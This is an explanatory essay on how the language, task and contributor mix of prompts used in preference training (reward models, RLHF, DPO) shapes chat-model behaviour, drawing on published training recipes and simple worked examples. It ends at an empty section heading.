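# How skew in the preference prompt distribution shows up in model behavior

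## Where prompts enter preference training

Chat models such as ChatGPT begin as programs that continue a piece of text. Developers turn them into assistants by training them further on prompts (requests) and answers. A large part of this work is preference training, in which someone compares two answers to the same prompt and records which is better, and the developer adjusts the model to give the better kind more often. Prompts come from paying customers, hired writers, logs of earlier chatbots, and programs that write them in bulk. The prompt pool is the set of prompts a developer draws on for training, and the prompt mix is the share of each language, task and topic in that pool.

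Suppose the prompt pool holds mostly English requests, many of them about programming, and a user in Mombasa asks the finished model in Swahili for help with a letter of condolence. Perhaps no one compared two Swahili letters during training. The model would then rely on general text from an earlier training stage and whatever carries over from comparisons on other topics. The letter may still be good, but how much the gap affects it probably depends on which stages of training lacked requests like this one.

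### From predicting text to imitating answers

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words of web pages, papers and code. The resulting base model has learned several languages and a good deal of programming, in proportions that depend on the pretraining text, but it has no settled habit of answering and may follow a question with more questions. In the classic recipe, user requests play no role at this stage, but this separation is now less strict. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data for every stage. The team deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into a late phase of base-model training.

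Supervised fine-tuning comes next, the first of three points at which prompts enter. The developer gathers prompts, obtains a good answer to each, and trains the base model to imitate those answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this at OpenAI for InstructGPT, which became the model for later chat systems. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts. In recent open recipes, stronger models write most of the answers, so the pools of prompts have grown. *Tulu 3* (2024), another open recipe, lists 939,344 prompts for this stage, and the chat version of Olmo 3 used 2.15 million.

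The imitation stage matters for the Swahili letter because it is the only step that provides a complete good answer to copy. The later steps rank answers that some model has already produced, so if no model in the process can write a decent condolence letter in Swahili, a rater has no decent letter to choose.

### Comparisons and the reward model

At the second entry point, the developer has one or more models write several answers to each prompt and asks a rater, either a person or another model, to judge them. Two answers to one prompt, with a judgment of which is better, form a preference pair. Because the judgment is only relative, a model can learn from a pair even if both answers are wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*.

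InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. A dataset can therefore have many pairs but few prompts, and the number of prompts seems to matter more. One experiment in *Tulu 3* expanded an existing comparison set from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding new prompts, and average benchmark performance barely changed. Adding pairs on new prompts raised scores on several benchmarks.

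The developer then trains a reward model on the pairs. This is a network that takes any prompt with any answer and returns one number, a score. Raters never supply such numbers, only wins and losses, and the usual bridge from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model. It comes from the matching of players in games, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recall while asking why it should suit language models at all. Each player has a rating, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings. With answers in place of players:

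$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the rater preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $r$ the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means making this loss as small as possible:

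$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's actual choice, averaged over all preference pairs in the dataset $D$. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower, so training adjusts the reward model most on pairs it has in the wrong order. The average is taken over the pairs as the developer collected them, so if one pair in a thousand concerns a letter in Swahili, such letters supply a thousandth of the terms.

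The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states that adding the same amount to every score under a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. Chess players in a league share opponents, so a chain of results connects nearly any two of them, but no such chain connects an answer about Python to a letter in Swahili. Comparisons of Python answers can inform the scoring of Swahili letters only through features that the network treats as common to both, such as politeness or staying on the subject.

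### Preference tuning

The third entry point is preference tuning, which changes the chat model itself. In this role the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In the classic form, reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to prompts from the pool, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable while penalizing the policy for moving far from the fine-tuned model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the prompts as starting states and each complete answer as a single action. The answer does not affect which prompt comes next, so the developer's pool alone determines which prompts the policy trains on.

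This pool needs only prompts, without example answers or comparisons. That makes it easy to fill, but the reward model may then have to score answers to kinds of prompts for which raters never compared answers. The penalty does not help much with this. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate. However, it works by limiting how far the answers to a given prompt can shift, which does nothing about a prompt that was unfamiliar to begin with.

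Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the fine-tuned starting model, and uses that score in the Bradley-Terry loss. Ordinary training on the preference pairs then makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, without sampling new answers or scoring them with a second model. A recipe that stops there has two prompt pools, because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

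Many recipes continue training after preference optimization. *Tulu 3* follows direct preference optimization with a round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward only if it is correct. This restricts the prompts to those with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and excludes requests such as writing a condolence letter. Ettinger and colleagues widened the stage by having another model grade open-ended chat answers. Even so, about 71 percent of the prompts in the reinforcement learning pool for their chat model are mathematics, code, or instructions with constraints that a program can check.

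A prompt on the list may also contribute nothing to training. The algorithm in Olmo 3 compares several of the current policy's answers to the same prompt, and when they all earn the same score, the comparison provides no training signal. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups and fill the batch with others. This removes prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the mix of prompts used to update the model can drift from the original list.

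### How far the pools can differ

InstructGPT used similar kinds of prompts in its three training stages. About 33,000 prompts went into the reward model and 31,000 into reinforcement learning. The supervised fine-tuning and reward model pools combined customers' prompts with prompts written by contractors, while the reinforcement learning pool held only customers' prompts. Lambert notes that the paper does not document whether prompts from one stage reappeared in another.

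The prompt mix varies more between training stages in the chat version of Olmo 3. Mathematics makes up 13 percent of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 10 percent of those for preference pairs and 37 percent of those for reinforcement learning. Aya, a collection of prompts in many languages, supplies just under 5 percent of the fine-tuning prompts and 2.5 percent of the preference prompts, while the reinforcement learning data lists no multilingual set. The developers also used WildChat, a log of real conversations with a chatbot, but took only the English ones for reinforcement learning. Someone who looked only at the fine-tuning data would overestimate how much training in other languages the finished model had.

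Some recent recipes split the third pool further. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one broad fine-tuning pool of 5.27 million examples, followed by four separate pools for reinforcement learning: 35,500 prompts for mathematics, 16,200 for instruction following, 16,000 for code and 8,500 for tool-based agent tasks. None of the four is for general conversation. Each pool is used to train a specialist model, and the specialists are then combined into one model. Lambert describes the same pattern in several other 2026 models, though he says laboratories are far from unanimous about it.

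Pools can also contain different prompts and still have much the same mix. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study of tuning methods, took both its fine-tuning prompts and 120,000 prompts for preference pairs from one public log of chatbot conversations, with no overlap between the two sets. So "separate pools" in a technical report may mean separate lists from a single source or different sources with different users. Only the second is likely to change the mix much.

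### Skew against use, and fit to a plan

Skew is a difference between two distributions: the prompt mix in training and the mix of requests that the model meets in use. Write $p(k)$ for the share of prompts of kind $k$ in the pool and $q(k)$ for its share in use. If programming makes up half of a pool and 15 percent of use (invented figures), the skew for programming is 35 percentage points. Half the sum of the absolute gaps over all kinds gives one number for the whole pool:

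$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert p(k) - q(k) \rvert$$

This is the fraction of the pool that a developer would have to replace to make the two mixes match. It is convenient but can mislead. If Swahili requests make up 1 percent of use, they add only half a percentage point to the total even when the pool contains none of them.

A prompt pool is skewed only relative to a particular use. The same prompts may closely match the traffic of a programming assistant but poorly match that of a general chatbot. The mix of requests a model receives can also change. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors write the first instruction-like prompts because customers seldom sent such requests to the older GPT-3 models, which handled them poorly. People ask a model for what they have found it can do, so a log of past use partly reflects an earlier model's strengths.

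Developers often judge a prompt pool by what they want the model to do well rather than by how people use it. Ouyang and colleagues start from "a distribution of prompts on which we want our model to produce aligned outputs", which reads like a statement of intention, and then fill it mainly with prompts from customers, so intended and actual use nearly matched in that project. The two can differ more in the case of *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor. Its developers tried removing all multilingual data from supervised fine-tuning because the model was not meant for multilingual tasks. A pool without that data fits their plan, but it is still skewed against people who use the model in other languages anyway.

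Developers also may not want their prompts to match real use. In experiments for *Tulu 3*, prompts written to target a skill, such as mathematics, improved that skill most, while real user queries improved general chat most. The final mix contains both. The developers chose their preference data by average score on a set of benchmarks, with attention to particular skills, so in practice the benchmarks served as the plan for the mix. Taste also affects the choice of prompts. Ettinger and colleagues capped WildChat at 35 percent of their preference mix, explaining in a footnote, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too."

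A developer's own tests can easily miss skew. The main test for InstructGPT used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. This was a sensible guard against memorized answers, but those customers came through the same channel as the customers whose prompts were used in training. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model works for people who would never have been on OpenAI's customer list. A large skew also doesn't guarantee a bad answer. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's data was in English, but Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which the untuned GPT-3 usually did not.

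## How an uneven prompt mix can change a model

Suppose nine in ten prompts in a pool concern programming and one in ten asks for a letter. Under ideal conditions, the standard objective of preference tuning produces the same model regardless of these shares, so the skew does not by itself make the model worse at writing letters. Skew can do harm only where real training departs from those conditions.

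### When every prompt has its own solution

Preference tuning by reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in the pool. The first term in the brackets is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they match. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) still uses this objective, up to a scaling constant, to analyze current reinforcement learning.

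For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the policy's average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the bracket equals

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a set of probabilities if it added up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

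and the whole objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\Big[\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The best policy therefore brings the divergence to zero and equals $\pi^*$ on every prompt in the pool, regardless of the shares $p(x)$. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and one scores a point higher. With $\beta=0.5$, the higher-scoring answer ends up $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as the other, a probability of 88 percent, whether the prompt makes up half of the pool or a thousandth of it.

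The result holds only for prompts with a positive share of the mix. If a kind of prompt is missing, the objective does not constrain the model's answers to it. The formula also includes the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a skew in the fine-tuning prompts can still affect the result. Finally, the derivation assumes that the policy can fit each prompt separately, that it is trained long enough to do so, and that the reward is correct. Real training meets none of these assumptions in full, and the choice of prompts matters in practice, since Sun and colleagues got better scores from one set of prompts than from another under the same fixed judge.

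### One tendency for two kinds of prompt

Users rarely type a prompt from the pool word for word, so tuning is useful only if it carries over to new requests. It does so because the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts. For the same reason, training on common prompts can affect the answers to rare ones.

Suppose a model has a single tendency $a$, the fraction of its answers that it formats as a list. For technical questions the ideal rate is 0.8 and for personal letters it is 0.2 (all figures invented). If technical questions make up 90 percent of the pool and training minimizes the squared distance from the ideal, the loss is

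$$L(a)=0.9\,(a-0.8)^2+0.1\,(a-0.2)^2$$

The squared loss is smallest at the weighted average, $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. Technical answers then miss their ideal rate by only 0.06, but about three in four letters are written as lists, when one in five should be. With a 50:50 mix, the best rate is 0.5, which is 0.3 off for both kinds. I use squared loss for convenience. The optimum under the KL objective averages log-odds instead of rates, but the results are almost the same, at 0.75 for the 90:10 mix and 0.5 for the 50:50 mix.

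Poor letters don't prove that the pool was skewed. If letters make up 10 percent of real requests, as they do in the pool, 0.74 is the best single rate available, and people who want letters are served poorly because there are few of them. Skew adds further error. If half of the real requests are for letters, a rate of 0.74 has an average squared error of 0.148, compared with 0.09 for a rate of 0.5.

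A second parameter indicating whether the request is for a letter would remove the conflict, since the model could then use 0.8 for one kind of request and 0.2 for the other. Large networks can easily represent such distinctions, so this example probably overstates how much they average when the difference is this plain. It seems more accurate for subtler differences, where training has done little to make the model distinguish two kinds of request.

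A task's share of the prompts is also an imperfect measure of its influence on shared parameters, so a developer who balances a pool by counting prompts may still have an unbalanced training run. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) tuned three small models on several tasks at once, sampled every task equally often, and compared the gradients, the parameter adjustments that each task produced. Squared gradients for programming were up to 15 times as large as those for a set of mathematics problems. In a purely mathematical mix, those for simple arithmetic reached 33 times the size of those for the other tasks. The tasks with larger gradients did not have more to learn. Programming had some of the smallest gains in reward, and sampling tasks in proportion to their gradients lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons. Neither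 prompt length nor current accuracy accounted for the differences in gradient size.

### Training that stops early

A prompt kind's share of the data affects how fast the model learns it, even when the kinds have no parameters in common. Suppose each kind has its own parameter, and training closes the gap to the ideal value at a rate of $p$ times the remaining gap, where $p$ is the kind's share. After time $t$, a fraction $e^{-pt}$ of the gap is left. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the common kind has about 1 percent of its gap left at $t=5$, and the rare kind has 61 percent. By $t=50$ the rare kind is below 1 percent too. Both kinds eventually reach the optimum of the derivation, but a model released at $t=5$ would be much less well tuned for users who send the rare kind of prompt.

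*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in machine translation. The models were trained on 600,000 English-Romanian sentence pairs together with at least 40 million pairs for a language with more data. When pairs were sampled in proportion to dataset size, the model underfitted Romanian. The usual remedy is to sample small datasets more often than their size warrants. A "temperature" $\tau$ controls this by making each dataset's share proportional to its size raised to the power $1/\tau$. High temperatures helped the model learn Romanian faster, but in the runs with French it began to overfit Romanian, fitting quirks of the few examples, before it had finished learning French. Starting at a temperature of 5 and later switching to proportional sampling worked better. In a larger experiment, this raised scores for low-resource languages by 3.1 points of BLEU,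 a measure of overlap with reference translations, and lowered scores for high-resource languages by 0.2. These models learned to translate from example sentences, so the results apply to preference tuning only by analogy.

Reinforcement learning adds another delay, because the policy can learn from a good answer only if it writes one. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already did so in about 3.5 percent of attempts learned it after roughly 40 steps without progress, while a smaller one that started near 0.5 percent never learned it. If one answer in 200 earns a reward, 96,000 attempts produce about 480 successes, but 200 attempts produce only about one. A model that starts out weak on a rare kind of prompt could therefore easily fail to improve on it at all. The problem should be milder with a reward model, which also scores mediocre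 answers, and Clay and colleagues confirm that partial credit can teach a behavior that a model almost never showed.

A developer who knows the mix of real use can also try to correct the loss directly with importance weighting, which weights each example by $q(k)/p(k)$, the share of its kind in use divided by its share in the pool. For a 90:10 pool and 50:50 use, the weights are 0.56 and 5, and in the list example they would move the rate from 0.74 to 0.5. This works because a model with one parameter can't avoid making errors, and the weights determine which kinds of example those errors fall on.

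Large networks can often fit every training example, and weights then matter much less. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network labeled as dogs. This effect had mostly vanished after 1,000 passes through the data, and a language model fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases behaved similarly. Theory for simpler networks suggests this happens because, once a network classifies all its examples correctly, further training moves the boundary toward the widest possible margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*,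 later gave a formal account of the effect.

This resembles the derivation above, where a flexible enough model trained for long enough reaches the same result whatever the shares. But preference tuning rarely runs that long. Im and Li (2024) note in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* that developers often tune language models for only a few passes over the data, and Byrd and Lipton found that their weights had a large effect early in training. Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect in long runs. The KL penalty might do something similar, though they did not test it. So both the prompt mix and attempts to correct it should matter in ordinary preference tuning, but how much should depend on when the developer stops training.

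Li and colleagues prove that weighting and resampling give the same average gradient, but that weighting makes the individual steps noisier. In their experiments, weighting also converged more slowly.

### Few comparisons and unreliable scores

The derivation also assumed a correct reward. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, of which 96,000 are in English and 200 in each of 20 other languages, and wants to know how often raters prefer a formal answer to a casual one. With $n$ comparisons and a true win rate $w$, the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is

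$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

Near $w=0.5$ this is about 0.16 percentage points for English and 3.5 points for each of the other languages. If raters in every language prefer the formal answer 53 percent of the time, the English data will almost certainly show that preference. In each smaller language, there is about a one in five chance that the sample favors the casual answer, so the developer should expect the wrong result in around four of the 20 languages.

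If more data is collected in the same proportions, each smaller language would need 480 times as many comparisons to match the present precision of English. Changing the mix improves precision in those languages with far less data. With 2,500 comparisons in each of the 20 smaller languages and 50,000 in English, the standard error falls to 1 point for the smaller languages and rises only to 0.22 for English.

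Tuning can magnify such errors because it searches for answers with high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. Sun and colleagues compared tuning on a judge's own scores with tuning on the scores of a reward model trained from that judge's choices. In one pair of runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the tuned model beat its starting point 78.6 percent of the time when tuned on the judge's scores and 57.3 percent when tuned on the reward model's. The reward model's score kept rising while the judge's score fell. Training and test prompts came from the same chat log, so this happened without any deliberate skew. On prompts with few comparisons, the reward model is less accurate even before tuning begins.

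The errors can be systematic. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which a reward model is right on every common prompt and wrong on the one rare prompt. The example has two abstract features, which one could think of as detail and warmth. Raters care about both, but somewhat more about warmth. On the common prompts, the two answers differ only in detail, so the comparisons carry no information about warmth and the fitted reward model puts all its weight on detail. On the rare prompt, perhaps a letter of condolence, the reward model picks the worse answer because the better one is slightly less detailed, though much warmer.

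Das and colleagues prove that drawing prompts uniformly at random can, with high probability, leave an error of this kind when there are far fewer comparisons than prompts. If the developer instead asks raters about the prompts where the reward model is least certain, the largest error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons. They measure the error on the worst prompt, which is a strict standard. In their example, the average loss over all prompts would be tiny.

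More data would eventually fix that reward model, but only if the model can represent the raters' judgment. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when a reward model cannot, even unlimited comparisons may fail to lead to the best policy. The paper is about answers that change as the policy changes, but the same reasoning applies to prompts. A reward model that cannot be accurate on every prompt ends up at a compromise weighted by its training mix, as the list-making rate did.

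Coverage theory tries to put a limit on the damage. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow the prompts behind the comparisons to differ from those the model meets in use. They prove that

$$\text{average reward error in use}\;\le\; C_{\text{prompt}}\cdot C_{\text{pol}}\cdot\sqrt{\text{mean squared error in training}}$$

where $C_{\text{pol}}$ grows as the policy's answers move away from the ones that raters compared. If prompts within each language are alike in training and use, the prompt coefficient is

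$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{q(k)^2}{p(k)}}$$

It equals 1 when the two mixes match. For the pool with 96,000 English comparisons, the formula gives these values for four invented patterns of use:

| Languages in use | $C_{\text{prompt}}$ |
|---|---|
| English only | 1.02 |
| 60 percent English, 2 percent for each other language | 2.09 |
| Equal shares of all 21 languages | 4.76 |
| One of the smaller languages only | 22.4 |

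Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the typical training error is 0.05, and the policy has not moved. The bound then limits the average error to about 0.05 for people who write only in English and 0.10 for the mixed population. For someone who writes only in a smaller language, the limit is 1.12, which is above the largest possible error on this scale. If the pool contains nothing in a language, the coefficient for its users is infinite. These users have no useful guarantee, but they don't necessarily get bad answers, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which nothing learned in English helps with other languages.

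Coverage of answers matters as well as coverage of prompts. According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, such as direct preference optimization, need that set to cover the possible answers broadly. Reinforcement learning can work with partial coverage if the learned reward stays within fixed limits. A loss on pairs constrains only the answers in those pairs, so probability can drift to a third answer that nobody compared. Reinforcement learning samples the policy's own answers and penalizes drift in them. Two hundred pairs in a language cover few answers, so direct methods may be more prone to this drift in that language.

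The effect of errors in the reward can also depend on how broad the prompt pool is. In their most extreme test, Clay and colleagues used random numbers as rewards. They report that this can sharpen a model on a narrow set of mathematics prompts that it already tends to answer correctly, because its most frequent answers collect the most accidental rewards. On a broad mix of prompts, they found that random rewards make the model less capable and its output more random. Their narrow pools had 100 prompts and their broad ones 10,000, so pool size may explain part of the difference.

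### When common prompts help rare ones

Sharing can also work in a rare prompt's favor. Im and Li derive how a preference pair on one prompt changes the model's behavior on another under direct preference optimization, in a simplified setting with one-word answers and only the last layer of the network in training. They follow the margin, which measures how much tuning has shifted the model toward the preferred answer. Each training pair changes the margin of a new prompt in proportion to

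$$\sigma(-m_i)\times\text{agreement}\times\text{similarity}$$

The first factor depends on the training pair's margin $m_i$ and shrinks as the model learns that pair. Agreement is 2 if both prompts have the same preferred and rejected answers, 0 if their answers have nothing in common, and −2 if the preference is reversed. Similarity compares the network's internal representations of the two prompts.

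Suppose 90 percent of the prompts in a pool are common and 10 percent are rare, with a similarity of 1 between rare prompts and 0.3 between a rare prompt and a common one. These figures are also invented. If both kinds have the same preferred answer, the initial push on a rare prompt is proportional to $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.3=0.37$, nearly four times the 0.1 from the rare pairs alone. If the preferences are opposite, it is proportional to $0.1-0.27=-0.17$, and tuning at first makes the model worse on rare prompts. The rare pairs can reverse this once the model has learned the common pairs and their push has faded, if training lasts long enough.

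Im and Li tested part of the theory by tuning every layer of Llama-2 to answer yes or no as various personas would. Margins grew more slowly as the number of personas rose from one to 16, as the theory predicted. However, every persona had the same number of examples, so the experiment did not test skew. They also found that the model's representations of prompts for different personas shared a large component, and were almost unrelated once that component was removed. General lessons, such as answering the question directly, may therefore spread more widely than specific ones.

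A reward model that relied on the 200 Swahili comparisons alone would typically be off by 3.5 points. One that applied the English win rate to Swahili would have almost no random error, but it would be off by the true difference between the languages. Borrowing from English is therefore better if the true rates differ by less than about 3.5 points. They may well be that close for a preference such as staying on the subject. The difference could easily be larger for how formal a condolence letter should be, and finding out would take more comparisons in Swahili or direct measurements of transfer between languages.

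## Early API customers and recruited contributors as sources of prompts

The examples so far assumed a share for each kind of prompt, but in a real pool the shares depend on who writes the prompts. OpenAI built InstructGPT largely on prompts from its own customers, while Anthropic, Meta and several open projects recruited people to write prompts.

### OpenAI's first customers

OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. For most of the InstructGPT project, it admitted customers from a waitlist. The first people on that list were OpenAI employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the eventual group "toward our own networks".

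Customers could send requests to the models from their own software in production, often on behalf of their users, or type prompts by hand into the Playground, a web page run by OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues used only Playground prompts, most of them sent to an early version of InstructGPT. A recurring notice told customers that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The pool therefore mostly records what developers and other early customers tried out by hand, and it represents people who used the customers' finished products only indirectly.

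The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, presumably because customers reuse templates, and kept at most 200 prompts per user. The reinforcement learning pool held 31,144 prompts, so no single user could supply more than about 0.6 percent of it. Users averaged six prompts each, which implies roughly 5,200 contributors. The cap keeps one heavy user from dominating the pool, but fifty similar companies could still each contribute 200 prompts for advertising copy.

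Customers wrote all the prompts for reinforcement learning, 80 percent of those for the reward model, and about 11 percent of those for supervised fine-tuning. Contractors based some of the remaining prompts on uses that applicants had described when they joined the waitlist.

Contractors also sorted the reward model's prompts by use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
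| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

"Generation" covers requests for new text, such as a story, an advertisement or a reply to an email. A question is "closed" if it comes with the text that contains the answer, and "open" otherwise. Programming has no separate row, and Ouyang and colleagues describe code as a tiny minority of the data. The 96 percent figure for English comes from a language classifier that made mistakes, and the team thought the true share might be 99 percent or more. Swahili is listed among the other languages the classifier detected, but no count is given.

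Gaps in the contractors' knowledge further limited which prompts produced preference data. Ouyang and colleagues generally told them to skip comparisons that required expertise they lacked, though contractors sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in languages they did not speak. A tax lawyer's question could therefore be among the customers' prompts but never produce a preference pair.

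Ouyang and colleagues state that OpenAI's customers did not represent all current or potential users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect. They add that customers and the customers' users can want different things. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

The defense of this pool is that it reflected how customers used the product at the time, and a model sold to them needed to handle their requests. The obvious alternative in 2022, training on public collections of academic language tasks, would have fitted much worse. Those collections are weighted toward tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18 percent of customers' requests. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Ouyang and colleagues also claim only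 that the method can fit a model to a specific group of people for a specific application.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* addresses the objection that the test prompts favored InstructGPT because people had written them for InstructGPT. Raters' preferences were much the same on prompts sent to the older GPT-3 models, a result OpenAI repeated in its announcement. But those prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, so the check tests the effect of prompting style more than the effect of who wrote the prompts.

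I find the defense convincing for the Playground but less so for production traffic, which the team left out. The defense also weakens as a product gains new users. The same prompts that fitted a few thousand customers in 2021 could be badly skewed for a chatbot open to the general public.

### People recruited to write prompts

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic hired crowdworkers to ask its models for help with any task that needed only text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision. At each turn the model gave two answers and the worker chose the better one. In a separate set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful answers. The workers came from two online freelance marketplaces, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and the team favored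 those who wrote sophisticated and varied dialogues. That probably improved the data, but it also selected against the short, dull requests that real users send.

Few people wrote this dataset, though published counts differ. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists 338,704 conversations from 143 users, or about 2,400 each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators. The first total is exactly twice the second, so Zheng and colleagues seem to have counted both answers in each pair as separate conversations. The true figure would then be about 1,200 to 1,500 comparisons per person, which still gives each worker's interests and habits a good deal of weight.

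OpenAssistant, by contrast, accepted anyone who volunteered. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 people, who supplied the prompts, most of the answers and the rankings. Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the project used a lottery to choose which ones to continue. At release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were just an opening prompt still waiting in the lottery. Most submitted prompts therefore had no ranked answers, but because the draw was random, the prompts that did should have roughly the same mix as the full set.

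English and Spanish messages dominate the dataset, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to how the project recruited contributors. It began in an English-speaking community of open-source machine learning enthusiasts, and prominent figures in the Spanish machine learning community then publicized it.

The team posted a survey for volunteers on the project's Discord chat channel and received 270 responses, representing about 2 percent of the volunteers. Respondents were overwhelmingly male but varied widely in education, knowledge of AI and reasons for taking part. People who follow a project's chat channel are likely to be its most committed members, so the survey is better evidence about them than about the thousands who wrote a prompt or two.

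Dolly, a dataset for supervised fine-tuning, came from the staff of the data firm Databricks. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi described the sample as close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries, mostly men, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". Despite the range of countries, the data is in English and the contributors shared an employer.

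Databricks also borrowed most of its task categories. According to the dataset card, as copied on DagsHub, employees wrote more than 15,000 records in eight categories, seven from the InstructGPT paper and one for anything else. The seven, listed in TensorFlow's catalog, don't include chat or rewriting, which together made up 15 percent of the prompts that OpenAI's contractors sorted. OpenAI's early customers thus influenced what Databricks employees wrote about, even though none of those customers' prompts went into Dolly.

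A developer that pays for prompts can also decide how many of each kind to buy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the mix for the human comparisons behind Meta's Llama 3. Annotators held conversations with the models and compared answers at each turn, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports:

| Category | Share of comparisons | Average turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 4.1 |
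| Coding | 6.93% | 3.2 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 1.6 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 1.8 |

Languages other than English together made up about a twentieth of the comparisons, not counting any non-English conversations in the other categories. The multilingual conversations were also less than half as long as the general English ones, so they contained fewer examples of a model handling a follow-up question. The table doesn't break down "general English" by topic. If annotators chose their own topics, as Anthropic's did, the mix of topics in four fifths of the data depended on their interests.

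### Why the number of contributors matters

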